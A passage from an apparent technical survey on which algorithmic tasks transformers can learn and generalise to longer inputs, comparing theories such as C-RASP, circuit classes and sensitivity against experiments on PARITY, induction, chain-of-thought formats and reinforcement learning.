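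The result is less extreme for a restricted version called C-RASP₊, in which programs can add counts but not subtract them, and so cannot check, for instance, whether a string has more a's than b's. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that C-RASP₊ expresses the same tasks as transformers with fixed numerical precision, including inside attention. They prove that strings of exponential length are always sufficient, and sometimes necessary. For example, the condition #[a] ≥ 1,000,000 takes only about 20 binary digits to write, but distinguishing it from a program that rejects everything takes a string with a million a's.

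A string of a million a's is easy to describe. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured each training string by its length in a compressed notation that writes each repeated part once, with the number of repetitions. They proved that for C-RASP₊ and for C-RASP of depth one, it is enough to train on strings whose compressed length is a fixed power of the program's size. This reduces the number of training strings from doubly exponential in the program's size to exponential. The network still has to read each string in full, and the strings can be as long as before.

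The new bound may explain why transformers fail in experiments to generalise on a task that C-RASP can express. The task is to recognise strings that contain an even number of a's and no more than 50 of them. A C-RASP program can do this by listing the 26 allowed counts, 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually generalise. But if k is the largest allowed count, the program's length grows in proportion to k, and the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k. Checking for more than k a's takes only one comparison with k, and the bound for that task grows only as a power of k. Zetzsche and colleagues confirmed that transformers generalise much better on this second task.

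Program length explains the difference, but running time doesn't, because an ordinary computer can do both tasks in a single pass. However, the exponential figure is an upper bound, and nobody has proved that the first task requires that many examples. Sensitivity would also predict the difference. In the first task, changing any symbol of a string with fewer than 50 a's changes the answer, while in the second a single change matters only when the count is right at the threshold.

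### Tests on regular languages

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language. They then trained transformers on many such languages, and C-RASP predicted which ones would generalise in length better than earlier classifications did. (It does misjudge some tasks.)

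Two of the languages are nearly identical. The first consists of all strings made by joining blocks of ab and bbaa, and the second of all strings made from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols continued to work on strings of up to 150 symbols for the first language, but not for the second.

This is because counts can locate a position within a block in the first language but not in the second. In the first language, the number of a's minus the number of b's drops below zero only inside a bbaa block, where it goes to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. Each block therefore reaches −1 twice and −2 once, so a C-RASP program can compare how often each value has occurred to determine which half of a block it is in, and so which symbol must come next. In the second language, the difference is 1 both after the first a of a block, when either symbol may follow, and after aab, when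 only b may. Counts over the whole string don't distinguish these cases because they don't show which kind of step came last.

Running time cannot explain this result, since an automaton recognises either language in one pass. Automaton size gives the wrong prediction, because transformers generalised on the first language, which needs five states, while the second needs only four (not counting the state for rejected strings). If training does prefer short descriptions, they must be short in terms of the operations a transformer can perform.

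### Fewer rules or fewer layers

RASP-L and C-RASP have no loops, so they cannot be used to test whether training favors short programs or programs with few successive steps. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language that allows loops. An ALTA program applies the same layer repeatedly, and a compiler turns it into the weights of a transformer whose layers are all identical. Attention moves information between tokens, and a list of rules determines how each token's variables change. Because of the loops, a program with few rules can take many successive steps.

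Shaw and colleagues compared two programs for computing PARITY. The sequential program passes a running answer from left to right, one position per layer, flipping it at each 1. For the string 101, the running answer starts at odd, stays odd at the 0, and becomes even at the last 1. This program needs seven rules, but it takes 19 layers to process a 20-bit string. The counting program needs one layer. A single attention head determines the number of ones, and the rules then give the answer for each possible count. For training strings of up to 20 bits, this program needs 31 rules.

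The sequential program works on strings of any length if it has enough layers. The counting program with 31 rules has no rule for a count above 20, so it works on a 30-bit string with 12 ones but not on one with 25.

Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. All of them behaved like the counting program, handling some longer strings but failing when a string had more ones than any training string. Liu and colleagues' PARITY networks had a similar weakness. A transformer with enough identical layers could have learned the seven-rule program, but none did.

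This is evidence against a preference for few rules, at least as ALTA counts them. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the networks' behaviour fits better with a preference for few layers. They found something similar on SCAN, where models translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their ALTA program for SCAN solves every example but needs up to 512 layers. Ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks generalised poorly, and giving them up to 512 layers didn't help.

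A weak gradient could also explain the failure to learn the sequential program, even without a preference for few layers, because a network that has learned only some of the program's steps may do no better than guessing. Shaw and colleagues also trained networks on every intermediate step instead of just the final answer, and these networks learned the program and succeeded on the longer strings. Only the feed-forward part had to learn, because the compiler had already set the attention weights. Training can therefore find the rules when given enough information about each step, so the problem may be a weak signal rather than a bias against serial computation. Jung and colleagues' recurrent transformer also learned a task with many successive steps.

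The comparison also depends on how one measures program length. The counting program is longer in ALTA because it needs rules for many different counts. A language with a built-in test for odd numbers could express it in one line, but that version would also work for counts above 20, where the trained networks failed.

Combining program length with running time doesn't resolve the problem either. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length in bits. If we count layers as time, using 19 layers instead of one adds only about four bits to the sequential program's score, while the counting program's 24 extra rules take at least 24 bits to write down. Levin's measure would therefore still give the lower score to the sequential program, which the networks didn't learn. An ordinary computer can carry out either method in time proportional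 to T, so Davidovich and Ringel's bound on running time doesn't favour either. For a transformer, the methods differ mainly in how many steps must happen one after another.

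## Seven theories compared with trained models

Most of the experiments so far test a single explanation on tasks chosen for that purpose. Altabaa and colleagues instead tested seven theories of transformers. They worked out which of 19 tasks should be easy or hard under each theory, then compared these predictions with how trained networks performed. Six of the theories concern expressivity, and only one concerns learnability.

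### What makes a task hard in each theory

Two of the theories assume hard attention, where each head reads a single token. If tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that an automaton can recognise without counting in cycles. PARITY isn't star-free because it requires counting in a cycle of two. If tokens can attend in both directions, hard-attention transformers can solve only problems in AC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Softmax transformers can solve only problems in TC0, which adds threshold gates. C-RASP gives a lower limit on what softmax transformers can solve, because every C-RASP program translates into one.

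Two more theories measure communication. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats tokens as machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with much less memory than the whole input needs. Under MPC, a task is easy if the number of rounds stays constant as the input grows. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the input in two and limits how much information can pass from the first part to the second. Under BAPO, a task is easy if, wherever the cut falls, a fixed number of bits about the first part and a fixed number of tokens from it are enough to work out the answer. Both theories allow unlimited computation once the information arrives. Nobody has proved a formal link between BAPO and real transformers.

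Sensitivity is the theory about learnability. It predicts that a task is hard to learn if the task's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input's length. The theory covers only yes-or-no functions of random bits, so it applies to nine of the tasks.

The theories disagree about most tasks. Under TC0 and MPC, 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy, and the only exceptions are the two that require deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph. Eight tasks count as easy under star-free languages and seven under C-RASP. Altabaa and colleagues proved the classifications that were missing from the literature.

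### Three ways to measure difficulty

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with vectors of length 256 on each task, at sizes from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They used between 256 and 65,536 training examples and 2,048 training steps per run. In the second, they trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Because length generalization depends on the architecture, they tried all 27 combinations of three network sizes and nine positional encodings. The two experiments took 13,650 training runs.

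The third experiment used five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received a description of the task, three solved examples and a new input of size 8 to 128. Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning off because the theories concern answers given without intermediate steps.

They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0 on most tasks. They counted a task as easy if at least one run or language model reached 90% at the largest size, or at every size in the second experiment. The table shows some of the tasks.

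| Task | Theories that predict "hard" | Learned at size 256? | Trained up to 32, correct up to 256? | Pretrained models at size 128? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| PARITY | Star-free, AC0, C-RASP, sensitivity | No | No | No |
| Reading the symbol at a given position | Star-free, C-RASP | Yes | Not comparable | No |
| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | No | No | No |
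| Balanced brackets, at most four deep | None | Yes | No | No |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | No | Yes | No |
| One-hop induction | C-RASP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-hop induction | C-RASP | No | No | No |
| Finding an edge in a list | Star-free, C-RASP | No | No | Yes |
| Finding whether a path joins two nodes | All six that apply | No | No | No |

No theory predicts every outcome correctly. The next table counts each theory's correct predictions. Its last row gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

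| Theory | Same size as in training | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

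C-RASP does best on the small networks. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which proved the guarantee for idealised learners, had earlier tested C-RASP on regular languages. C-RASP predicted length generalization better than older measures such as dot-depth, which ranks star-free languages by complexity. Transformers generalised on a language of dot-depth 12 but failed on one of dot-depth 2.

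For pretrained models, none of the seven theories does as well as calling every task hard.

### Why "hard" is the safer prediction

Across all seven theories, predictions of "hard" were right in 34 of 40 cases and predictions of "easy" in 47 of 83 when networks were tested on inputs of the size they were trained on. On longer inputs, the figures were 27 of 34 and 33 of 68. For pretrained models, they were 38 of 40 and 11 of 69.

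This difference arises partly because most tasks turned out to be hard. At the training size, 11 of the 19 were, so always guessing "hard" would have been about 58% accurate. The theories' 85% is clearly better. For pretrained models, the same strategy would have been 88% accurate, so the theories' 95% is only a small improvement.

Predictions that a task is easy fail more often than predictions that it is hard, because the theories behind them don't show that a transformer will learn the task. TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so a task inside it may still be impossible for them. Other theories rely on hand-built weights, which training may never find.

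The outcomes also depend on how the experiments were set up. Networks of a single architecture, with rotary positional encoding, failed when trained directly on 256 pairs of brackets with no depth limit. A network with no positional encoding succeeded at 256 pairs after training on at most 32, so the first experiment understates what transformers can learn. Performance on binary addition improved with more data and varied widely between runs, which also points to a difficulty in training.

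Some successes were also fragile. The parity of a few hidden bits counts as easy, but at most one run in 25 succeeded at each string length of 64 or more. Weak gradients would explain this, since longer strings contain more possible sets of bits.

Limits on what a transformer can compute at every length, such as those from AC0 or C-RASP, correctly predict that the networks fail on PARITY, but they cannot explain the failure on strings of only eight bits. At that size, with 65,536 training examples, the networks got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right, even though a network with about three million weights has ample capacity to memorise all 256 eight-bit strings. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is optimisation, and suspect that sensitivity is closest to the cause.

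Even sensitivity may not fully explain this failure. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long inputs, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers learned PARITY on strings of up to 10 bits when trained only on final answers. The short training runs may therefore have contributed to the failure.

### Counting and looking things up

Networks learned MAJORITY and generalised to longer strings, although the task is hard according to the theories based on star-free languages, AC0 and BAPO. A head that reads one token at a time cannot count the tokens, but softmax attention can average over them. BAPO excludes the task because the number of bits needed to pass on a count grows with the input. This growth is very slow, and a count of up to 256 fits in nine bits, so BAPO gives little reason to expect failure at the sizes tested.

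C-RASP is wrong in the opposite direction. It can count, but it cannot select a position based on what a token contains. This matters for k-hop induction, which starts at the last symbol. Each hop goes to the current symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, then to the symbol just after it. In the sequence d a c b d a b, the last symbol is b, the previous b is in fourth place, and the first hop leads to the d in fifth place. The second hop finds the d at the start and leads to the a after it. A third hop fails because no a comes earlier.

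Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can perform even one hop when the alphabet has at least four symbols. Their proof uses the fact that C-RASP provably cannot decide whether a string of a's, b's and e's contains two b's with nothing but e's between them. They put a marker q before every a and every b, and write each e twice. One hop from any q leads to the previous q and then to the letter after it, which is the most recent a or b. A C-RASP program that performed one hop could therefore check, at each b, whether the previous a or b was also a b, which would solve the impossible task.

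Small transformers nevertheless learned one-hop induction at every size, and 5 of the 27 architectures generalised from size 32 to 256. This agrees with Davidovich and Ringel's finding that a two-layer network captured a similar task.

Chaining hops was much harder. Networks learned two hops only at size 8 and never learned three. The trained network had four layers, and three are enough for two or three hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, constructed a transformer that performs k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and one head per layer. Weak gradients may be the reason here as well. No symbol follows itself in these sequences, so learning one hop lets a network rule out one of the four symbols as the two-hop answer but otherwise helps little.

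C-RASP's difficulty with lookup can also be measured by program size. Suppose the input lists 2^m keys, each with a value of yes or no, and ends with one key whose value must be returned. A single softmax head can do this with vectors of length m + 2, by giving the highest score to the matching key. A C-RASP program must compute its counts over the list before the final key appears, so those counts must record the whole list. With L = 2^m keys there are 2^L possible lists, while s counts between 0 and L can take at most (L + 1)^s combinations of values. The program therefore needs at least L/log₂(L + 1) counts. For m = 20, that is more than 50,000 counts, compared with vectors of length 22 for the softmax head.

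In experiments, softmax networks solved this task perfectly for m from 2 to 6. Networks restricted to uniform attention fell to about 55% accuracy at m = 6, close to chance. The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because 64 counts are enough at m = 6 and the larger network could probably store them in its vectors of length 256. Learning to use the counts seems to have been difficult too.

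### The best positional encoding depends on the task

No single type of positional encoding worked for every task. Sinusoidal encodings, which give each position a fixed vector, generalised on the task of reading the symbol at a given position among the first 20. Relative encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens, worked for one-hop induction. Only a network without positional encoding succeeded on brackets nested to any depth.

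These results fit what each task requires. An address refers to a fixed position. Induction requires each token to attend to the one just before it, so it depends on the distance between tokens. Checking brackets requires only counts, and the C-RASP program for it uses no positions.

Two theoretical papers examine the role of distance. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studies a task where the network must select a token by its position. With rotary encodings, the learned rule moves with the token and so still applies to longer inputs, while absolute encodings tie the rule to the positions seen in training. Accuracy still declines with length because attention spreads over more tokens. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) analyses a single head that uses only positions. Such a head can generalise when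 the right token is always the same number of steps back. It provably cannot generalise on copying or reversing a sequence if the encoding meets a certain condition. Across 2,625 measurements of trained models, a score calculated before training separated the successful pairs of encoding and task from the unsuccessful ones.

However, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary encodings may impair length generalization in practice, and that theorists find them harder to model than ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

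Changing the positional encoding does not affect the task's running time, sensitivity or globality degree, so a measure of the task alone cannot predict whether a network will generalise. A predictive measure has to take the architecture into account, as versions of C-RASP with added positional operations do.

### Pretrained models fail on different tasks

The only two kinds of task the pretrained models reliably solved were checking whether all the bits are 1 and finding an edge in a list. On longer inputs, they failed at MAJORITY, one-hop induction and reading the symbol at a given position, all of which small networks learned. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, so newer ones may do better. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested.

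Each small network trained on thousands of examples of one task, and each position it had to look up was a single token. The language models had to follow written instructions and match a numeral to a place in a list, so their failures don't show that the transformer architecture is incapable of looking up a position.

Finding an edge was the reverse case. Small networks failed when training gave them only the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues also labelled each listed edge as right or wrong during training, and put the question before the list, the network learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. The network could represent the search, but the earlier training had not provided enough information to learn it.

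Pretraining may help with this kind of lookup. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, found that it strengthens the circuits for induction and makes some retrieval and copying easier. It did not remove the difficulty of retrieving an item that occurs more than once, although further training on the task could. That difficulty may be why the language models failed at one-hop induction, where each of the four symbols occurs about 32 times in 128 positions and the model has to find the most recent occurrence.

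### Testing the running-time bound in the same way

Altabaa and colleagues did not include Davidovich and Ringel's running-time bound among the seven theories. An ordinary computer can do all 19 tasks in time roughly proportional to input length, so the bound excludes none of them. If we scored it like TC0, treating every task it doesn't exclude as easy, it would be right on 8 of 19 tasks at the training size, 6 of 16 on longer inputs and 2 of 17 for pretrained models, lower than any theory that covers all the tasks. The bound is only an upper limit, so these scores don't refute it, but they show that running time cannot explain which of these tasks networks learn.

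A proper test would compare tasks above the limit with tasks below it that have similar sensitivity, depth and demands on position, so that a difference in results could be attributed to running time. Tasks above the limit are hard to find because their random instances must be slow to solve. Davidovich and Ringel say their framework covers the travelling-salesman problem for points in space. That problem is NP-hard, but NP-hardness describes its worst instances rather than random ones.

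The inputs would have to be much longer as well. By Davidovich and Ringel's count, the four-layer network in the first experiment performs about 4,096·T² operations on T tokens. Ignoring constants, a task that takes T³ steps exceeds this only when T is above 4,096, far beyond the sizes that Altabaa and colleagues used. The test would also have to run each experiment at several widths to check that extra width doesn't help.

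Finally, the training would have to follow the definition of capture. Altabaa and colleagues' test on longer inputs allows no further examples, while their test at the training size allows up to 65,536 at each size. Capture falls between the two, so a network could fail the test on longer inputs and still capture the task. Every task would also need the same starting sizes and training schedule. Then a clear case of capture above the limit would be strong evidence against the bound. Failures above the limit would support the bound only if networks of the same design captured the matching tasks below the limit.

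## How intermediate steps, training data and architecture change what is learned

A change that makes a task learnable can help to identify what was blocking it, because too few layers, high sensitivity and weak gradients call for different remedies. When the change is adding written intermediate steps, the cause is hard to identify because these steps often remove several obstacles at once. Easier training examples and changes of architecture affect fewer obstacles.

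### PARITY in small steps

Take the string 1011. A network that answers in a single pass has to compute a function of all four bits, and flipping any of them reverses the answer. With chain of thought, the network can write the parity of the bits so far after each one:

| Step | Last written answer | Next bit | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | Odd | 0 | Odd |
| 3 | Odd | 1 | Even |
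| 4 | Even | 1 | Odd |

Each new answer depends on at most the last written answer and the next bit. Its sensitivity is therefore at most 2 for strings of any length, while PARITY of 100 bits computed in one pass has a sensitivity of 100. The first bit still affects the final answer, but only through the written tokens. During training the network receives the correct earlier answers, so it only has to learn one rule with two inputs.

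Hahn and Rofin prove that the same holds for every finite automaton. If a network writes down each state, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant however long the input is, so their theorem no longer requires a sharp minimum. They tested this on PARITY with an encoder-decoder transformer. Sharpness stayed low and hardly increased with length, even at about 300 bits. In networks that answered in one pass, it rose steadily as the strings grew from 4 to 30 bits. Hahn and Rofin point out that expressivity cannot explain this benefit, because a transformer can already represent PARITY in a single pass.

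The written steps also strengthen the gradient. They reduce the globality degree of a hidden k-bit parity from k to 2. Abbe and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the parity of the first half of a string. When the written steps were running parities, the networks learned the task efficiently from every random starting point, even when the answer depended on 200 bits out of 400. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2025) proved that, in their setting, a one-layer transformer learns a hidden parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate parities.

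These successes are on strings of the lengths used in training. At every step, the network also has to find the next bit in the string, which can fail on longer strings.

### Who chooses the steps

Running parities work because someone who knew the procedure put them in the training data. Abbe and colleagues asked what happens without that help. They call a scratchpad agnostic if the network can write anything before answering and the training loss depends only on the final answer. Such a scratchpad provides extra memory and computation, which would be enough if a lack of either were the obstacle.

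Abbe and colleagues prove that an agnostic scratchpad doesn't help on their variant of the cycle task, in which the network must distinguish one long cycle from three short ones. The proof is almost the same as the one for their theorem about networks without a scratchpad. At the start of training, the text that a random network writes is no more related to the correct rule than to the many scrambled versions of it. Changing a token in that text therefore has almost no systematic effect on whether the final answer is right, so the gradient doesn't show which tokens would be useful. They conjecture that an agnostic scratchpad doesn't help on any task with a high globality degree.

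In an educated scratchpad, the training data include the correct steps, which for the cycle task follow the edges from the first named node. Suppose one cycle runs a → x → q → a, another runs b → y → t → b, and the question is whether a path joins a and t. The network writes a, x, q, a and then answers no, because the search has returned to a without meeting t. To write each next node, it only has to find the edge that leaves the current one. This lowers the globality degree from at least n to 3, and the network easily learned the task on graphs much harder than those it could learn without the steps.

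However, the network had not learned to search for as long as necessary. Abbe and colleagues trained it on 24-node graphs in which every search took six steps. It was perfect on graphs of this kind but failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12 steps.

In their third format, the inductive scratchpad, a mask limits the network to the question and the latest state it has written. Position numbers restart with each new state, so the twelfth step has the same form as the sixth. With this format, the network could handle the longer searches. A recurrent network has the same restriction by design.

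Inductive scratchpads also extended PARITY and addition to longer inputs. The table gives typical results over ten random starting points.

| Task and format | Longest training inputs | Longest inputs handled well |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY, with random gaps between bits | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Addition, with random gaps between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, with both numbers shifted at each step | 4 digits | 26 digits |

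The network generalized best to longer numbers with the format that shifts both numbers one place to the right at each step. The next two digits to add are then always at the ends, so the network doesn't have to track its position. In the other two formats, it does this with a numerical pointer. The random gaps spread up to 30 training bits over 60 possible places so that the network learns all 60 position numbers, but it would have no trained position number for a 61st bit.

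All these formats require a designer who knows which state to carry forward. The mask only stops the model from using irrelevant history.

### A ceiling on learning with chain of thought

A transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine, given the right weights. Kraus and colleagues prove that this advantage can disappear when the transformer must also generalise to longer inputs. They assume a fixed set of tokens, standard positional encodings and the idealised learner from the guarantee for C-RASP, the counting language. If C-RASP can express both a task's intermediate steps and its answer, the task is in TC0, however many steps there are. So even with chain of thought, the learner cannot guarantee success at every length on problems outside TC0.

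In the proof, Alice has the input, and Bob has to produce the chain of thought without seeing it. A C-RASP program works by counting, and each count is a total over the input plus a total over what Bob has written. Bob can work out the second total himself, so he only needs Alice to send the totals over the input and a few values near the input's end.

With five totals over an input of 1,000 tokens, Alice can send at most 1,001⁵ different messages. For a fixed program, the number of possible messages grows only as a power of the input's length. A threshold circuit of constant depth can compute the totals, then use a table of all possible messages to look up the answer Bob would eventually reach. The table stores only Bob's final answers, so its size doesn't depend on how many tokens he writes to reach them.

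Evaluating a nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" probably lies outside TC0, as does tracking swaps of five objects. Kraus and colleagues show that, for such problems, the idealised learner fails at infinitely many training lengths under some rule for choosing test lengths. The theorem doesn't specify how much longer the test inputs must be, so it doesn't rule out a network trained on 30 swaps handling 60. It also doesn't describe gradient descent, which might do worse than the idealised learner or find something the theory leaves out.

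Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, applies the ceiling to language. Sentences such as "either both true and false or true" can nest to any depth, and working out their truth values is as hard as evaluating formulas. Wei concludes that if TC0 is smaller than the class that contains formula evaluation, a pure transformer cannot learn to interpret all nested sentences from finite data. This conclusion depends on unlimited depth. Wei cites evidence that nesting in natural language rarely exceeds five levels, and the theorem does not rule out learning five levels, or even 12.

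### Markers and recorded changes

In the standard simulation of a Turing machine, the network reads a memory cell by finding the latest entry for that cell, which gets harder as entries accumulate. Kraus and colleagues identify this lookup as one barrier to length generalization, and copying text with repetitions as another.

The remedy has two parts. First, each memory cell gets its own token, called a signpost, so the network can match cells by name instead of calculating positions. Second, the network records each change in a cell's value instead of the value itself. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. It has changed to 1 once more than it has changed back, so it must now contain 1. The network only needs to count the changes, whatever their order.

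With unlimited signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. The chain of thought needs about four tokens for each step of a one-tape machine, plus tokens to write out the result. No real model has infinitely many tokens, but Kraus and colleagues note that a context window of N tokens needs at most N/2 signposts, or 500,000 for a window of a million tokens.

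PARITY lies in TC0 and doesn't need intermediate steps, but when they are used, their format still matters. For the string 0010100, the usual chain of thought gives the parity after every bit: even, even, odd, odd, even, even, even. Another version starts with "even" and adds an answer only for each 1: even, odd, even. The first version requires the network to find the bit that corresponds to the next answer. In the second, the network can alternate between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more answer than there are ones in the string. Deciding when to stop requires comparing two counts, which C-RASP can do.

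Kraus and colleagues tested these formats by using gradient descent to train transformers with six layers and about 25 million parameters. They trained the networks on problems of up to 30 bits, swaps or formula elements and tested them on problems of up to 60.

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Revised format |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Failed on longer strings | Generalised to twice the training length when it recorded changes |
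| Evaluating formulas | Generalised less well | Improved markedly with signposts |
| Swaps of five objects | Generalised less well | Reached 1.7 times the training length with signposts, and did better still when it also recorded changes |

These results are from the best three random starts, which Kraus and colleagues chose partly for their accuracy on longer problems. The results therefore show what training with these formats can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. Swaps were especially difficult. When training problems had up to 50 swaps, only one run generalised to longer problems. Kraus and colleagues attribute this to too little training.

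An analysis of the mistakes supports their explanation. In a version of the task with only two kinds of object, the network copied the wrong item far less often when it had signposts. It still often updated the state incorrectly on long sequences, but recording changes kept those errors low. Signposts and recorded changes therefore seem to address different difficulties, as the theory predicts.

The formats also helped three pretrained models, Qwen2.5, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Numbers used as signposts in the prompt generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps, mostly on longer problems. In another test, the models read a short program that repeatedly reassigned variables, then had to give the final values without intermediate steps. They did better when comments gave the old and new values at each change. These models are much weaker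 than current ones, which may already use suitable formats without being prompted to.

### Easier examples and repeated layers

Adding easier training problems can strengthen a weak gradient without revealing any intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues' smallest network could not learn the cycle task with n = 7 from examples of that size alone. When trained on equal shares of every size from 2 to 7, it learned the sizes in order of difficulty and began to beat chance on n = 7 within 30,000 training steps.

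Curriculum learning, which introduces the sizes one after another, led to high accuracy slightly sooner than the fixed mixture did, though the mixture produced the first signs of progress earlier. The network moved on to a larger size once it reached 95% accuracy, while still training on the smaller ones. Dropping the smaller sizes made training faster still, but the network then lost its ability to solve them.

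These experiments add no layers, and the large problems are as sensitive as before, so the improvement must come from a better training signal. Easy examples provide partial solutions that gradient descent can build on. But even with a curriculum, the cycle task took far longer to learn than it did with written steps. Easier examples also can't make up for missing layers, and examples beyond a network's capacity can strengthen a shortcut, as with Ye and colleagues' graphs.

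Looped transformers, such as Jung and colleagues' recurrent transformer, apply the same layer repeatedly, so whatever the layer learns is available at every step. This probably explains the recurrent transformer's advantage on longer sequences of swaps, but the gains from looping can be modest. Abbe and colleagues describe an earlier design with shared layers, the neural data router, that handled simple arithmetic with up to three more operations than its training examples had.

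The neural data router needs at least as many layers as the problem has operations. A model that writes out its steps avoids this limit because each new token adds a forward pass. Shaw and colleagues' PARITY experiments suggest that looping also does not solve the gradient problem if training provides only final answers.

### Learned non-linearities

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, changed a more basic part of the architecture, its nonlinear functions. Apart from layer normalisation, the main ones are the softmax in the attention and the GeLU in the feed-forward layers, a fixed curve that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. Teney and colleagues replaced the softmax and GeLU with curves made of short straight segments, whose heights they could adjust by gradient descent.

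The first stage of training used eight parallel networks that had different weights but shared the same curves, with one set of data to adjust the weights and another to adjust the curves. This discouraged curves that suited only one network. The second stage froze the curves and trained new networks from random weights in the usual way, so any advantage of the new networks came from a better starting design, not from weights carried over from the first stage.

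The new networks learned to add four-digit numbers and to do nested arithmetic modulo 7 two to three times faster than standard transformers. On some tasks they also succeeded more consistently across random initializations, or reached perfect accuracy on new examples where standard networks had only fitted the training data.

The gains on longer inputs were smaller. On copying, Teney and colleagues trained the weights on sequences of up to 10 tokens and tested the networks on 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely. ALiBi, the positional encoding that favours nearby tokens, improved the results somewhat, and adding learned curves improved them further. But the curves had an advantage, because the data used to adjust them included sequences of up to 15 tokens.

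Curves learned on one task rarely helped on another. The main exception was transfer between addition and addition with reversed digits, which are closely related. In many other combinations, the specialised design did worse than a standard transformer. On natural language and computer code, learned curves improved performance only slightly, but the improvements carried over much better from one dataset to another.

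Some procedures became much easier to learn when the curves changed, although none required less computation. The inductive bias therefore depends on details of the architecture that running time doesn't capture. The lack of transfer is also evidence against a single scale of complexity for all algorithms. If there were one, a design that made complex algorithms easier to learn should have helped with many of these tasks.

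The earlier paper *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about networks without attention. The researchers learned new non-linearities for more than 20 datasets. On image classification, the learned non-linearities were close to those already in common use. On regression and tabular data, they improved accuracy by helping networks represent more irregular functions. On some algorithmic tasks, they eliminated grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new examples. The delay therefore seems to come partly from a mismatch between task and architecture, not from the task alone.

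All these networks were tiny by current standards. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between designs may vanish with more data.

### Rewards for correct answers

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. The model writes a chain of thought, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the tokens that led to correct answers more likely. This method resembles Abbe and colleagues' agnostic scratchpad because nobody has to supply the steps. Their theorem suggests that a model trained this way from random weights would face the same barrier on tasks with a high globality degree.

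Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes experiments in which four-layer transformers tracked rearrangements of five objects over 32 steps. After supervised training had brought accuracy to 100%, reinforcement learning changed nothing, because every attempt received the same reward and the gradient vanished. The experiments therefore started from networks that had trained on worked examples for only 3,000 training steps and still made many mistakes. The gradient also vanishes for a network that never succeeds, because all its attempts receive zero reward.

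Rewards for final answers alone can teach a transformer to reason its way to the answer, but only with the right training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for a task in which the input lists the edges of two separate chains and the network has to name the last node of the chain that contains a given node. Including short chains is one plausible way to provide such data, because a network can sometimes complete them by luck and then build on those successes.

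Reinforcement learning can change which intermediate steps a model writes, and therefore which functions it has to compute in one pass. It doesn't change the architecture, so the computation of each token still has the same limits on depth and sensitivity. Pretraining may matter a great deal, because text written by people contains many worked solutions that a model can imitate before it receives any reward. The results on small networks don't establish whether reinforcement learning can discover procedures that were effectively absent from pretraining, or mostly makes familiar ones more reliable.

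### Long reasoning and tools

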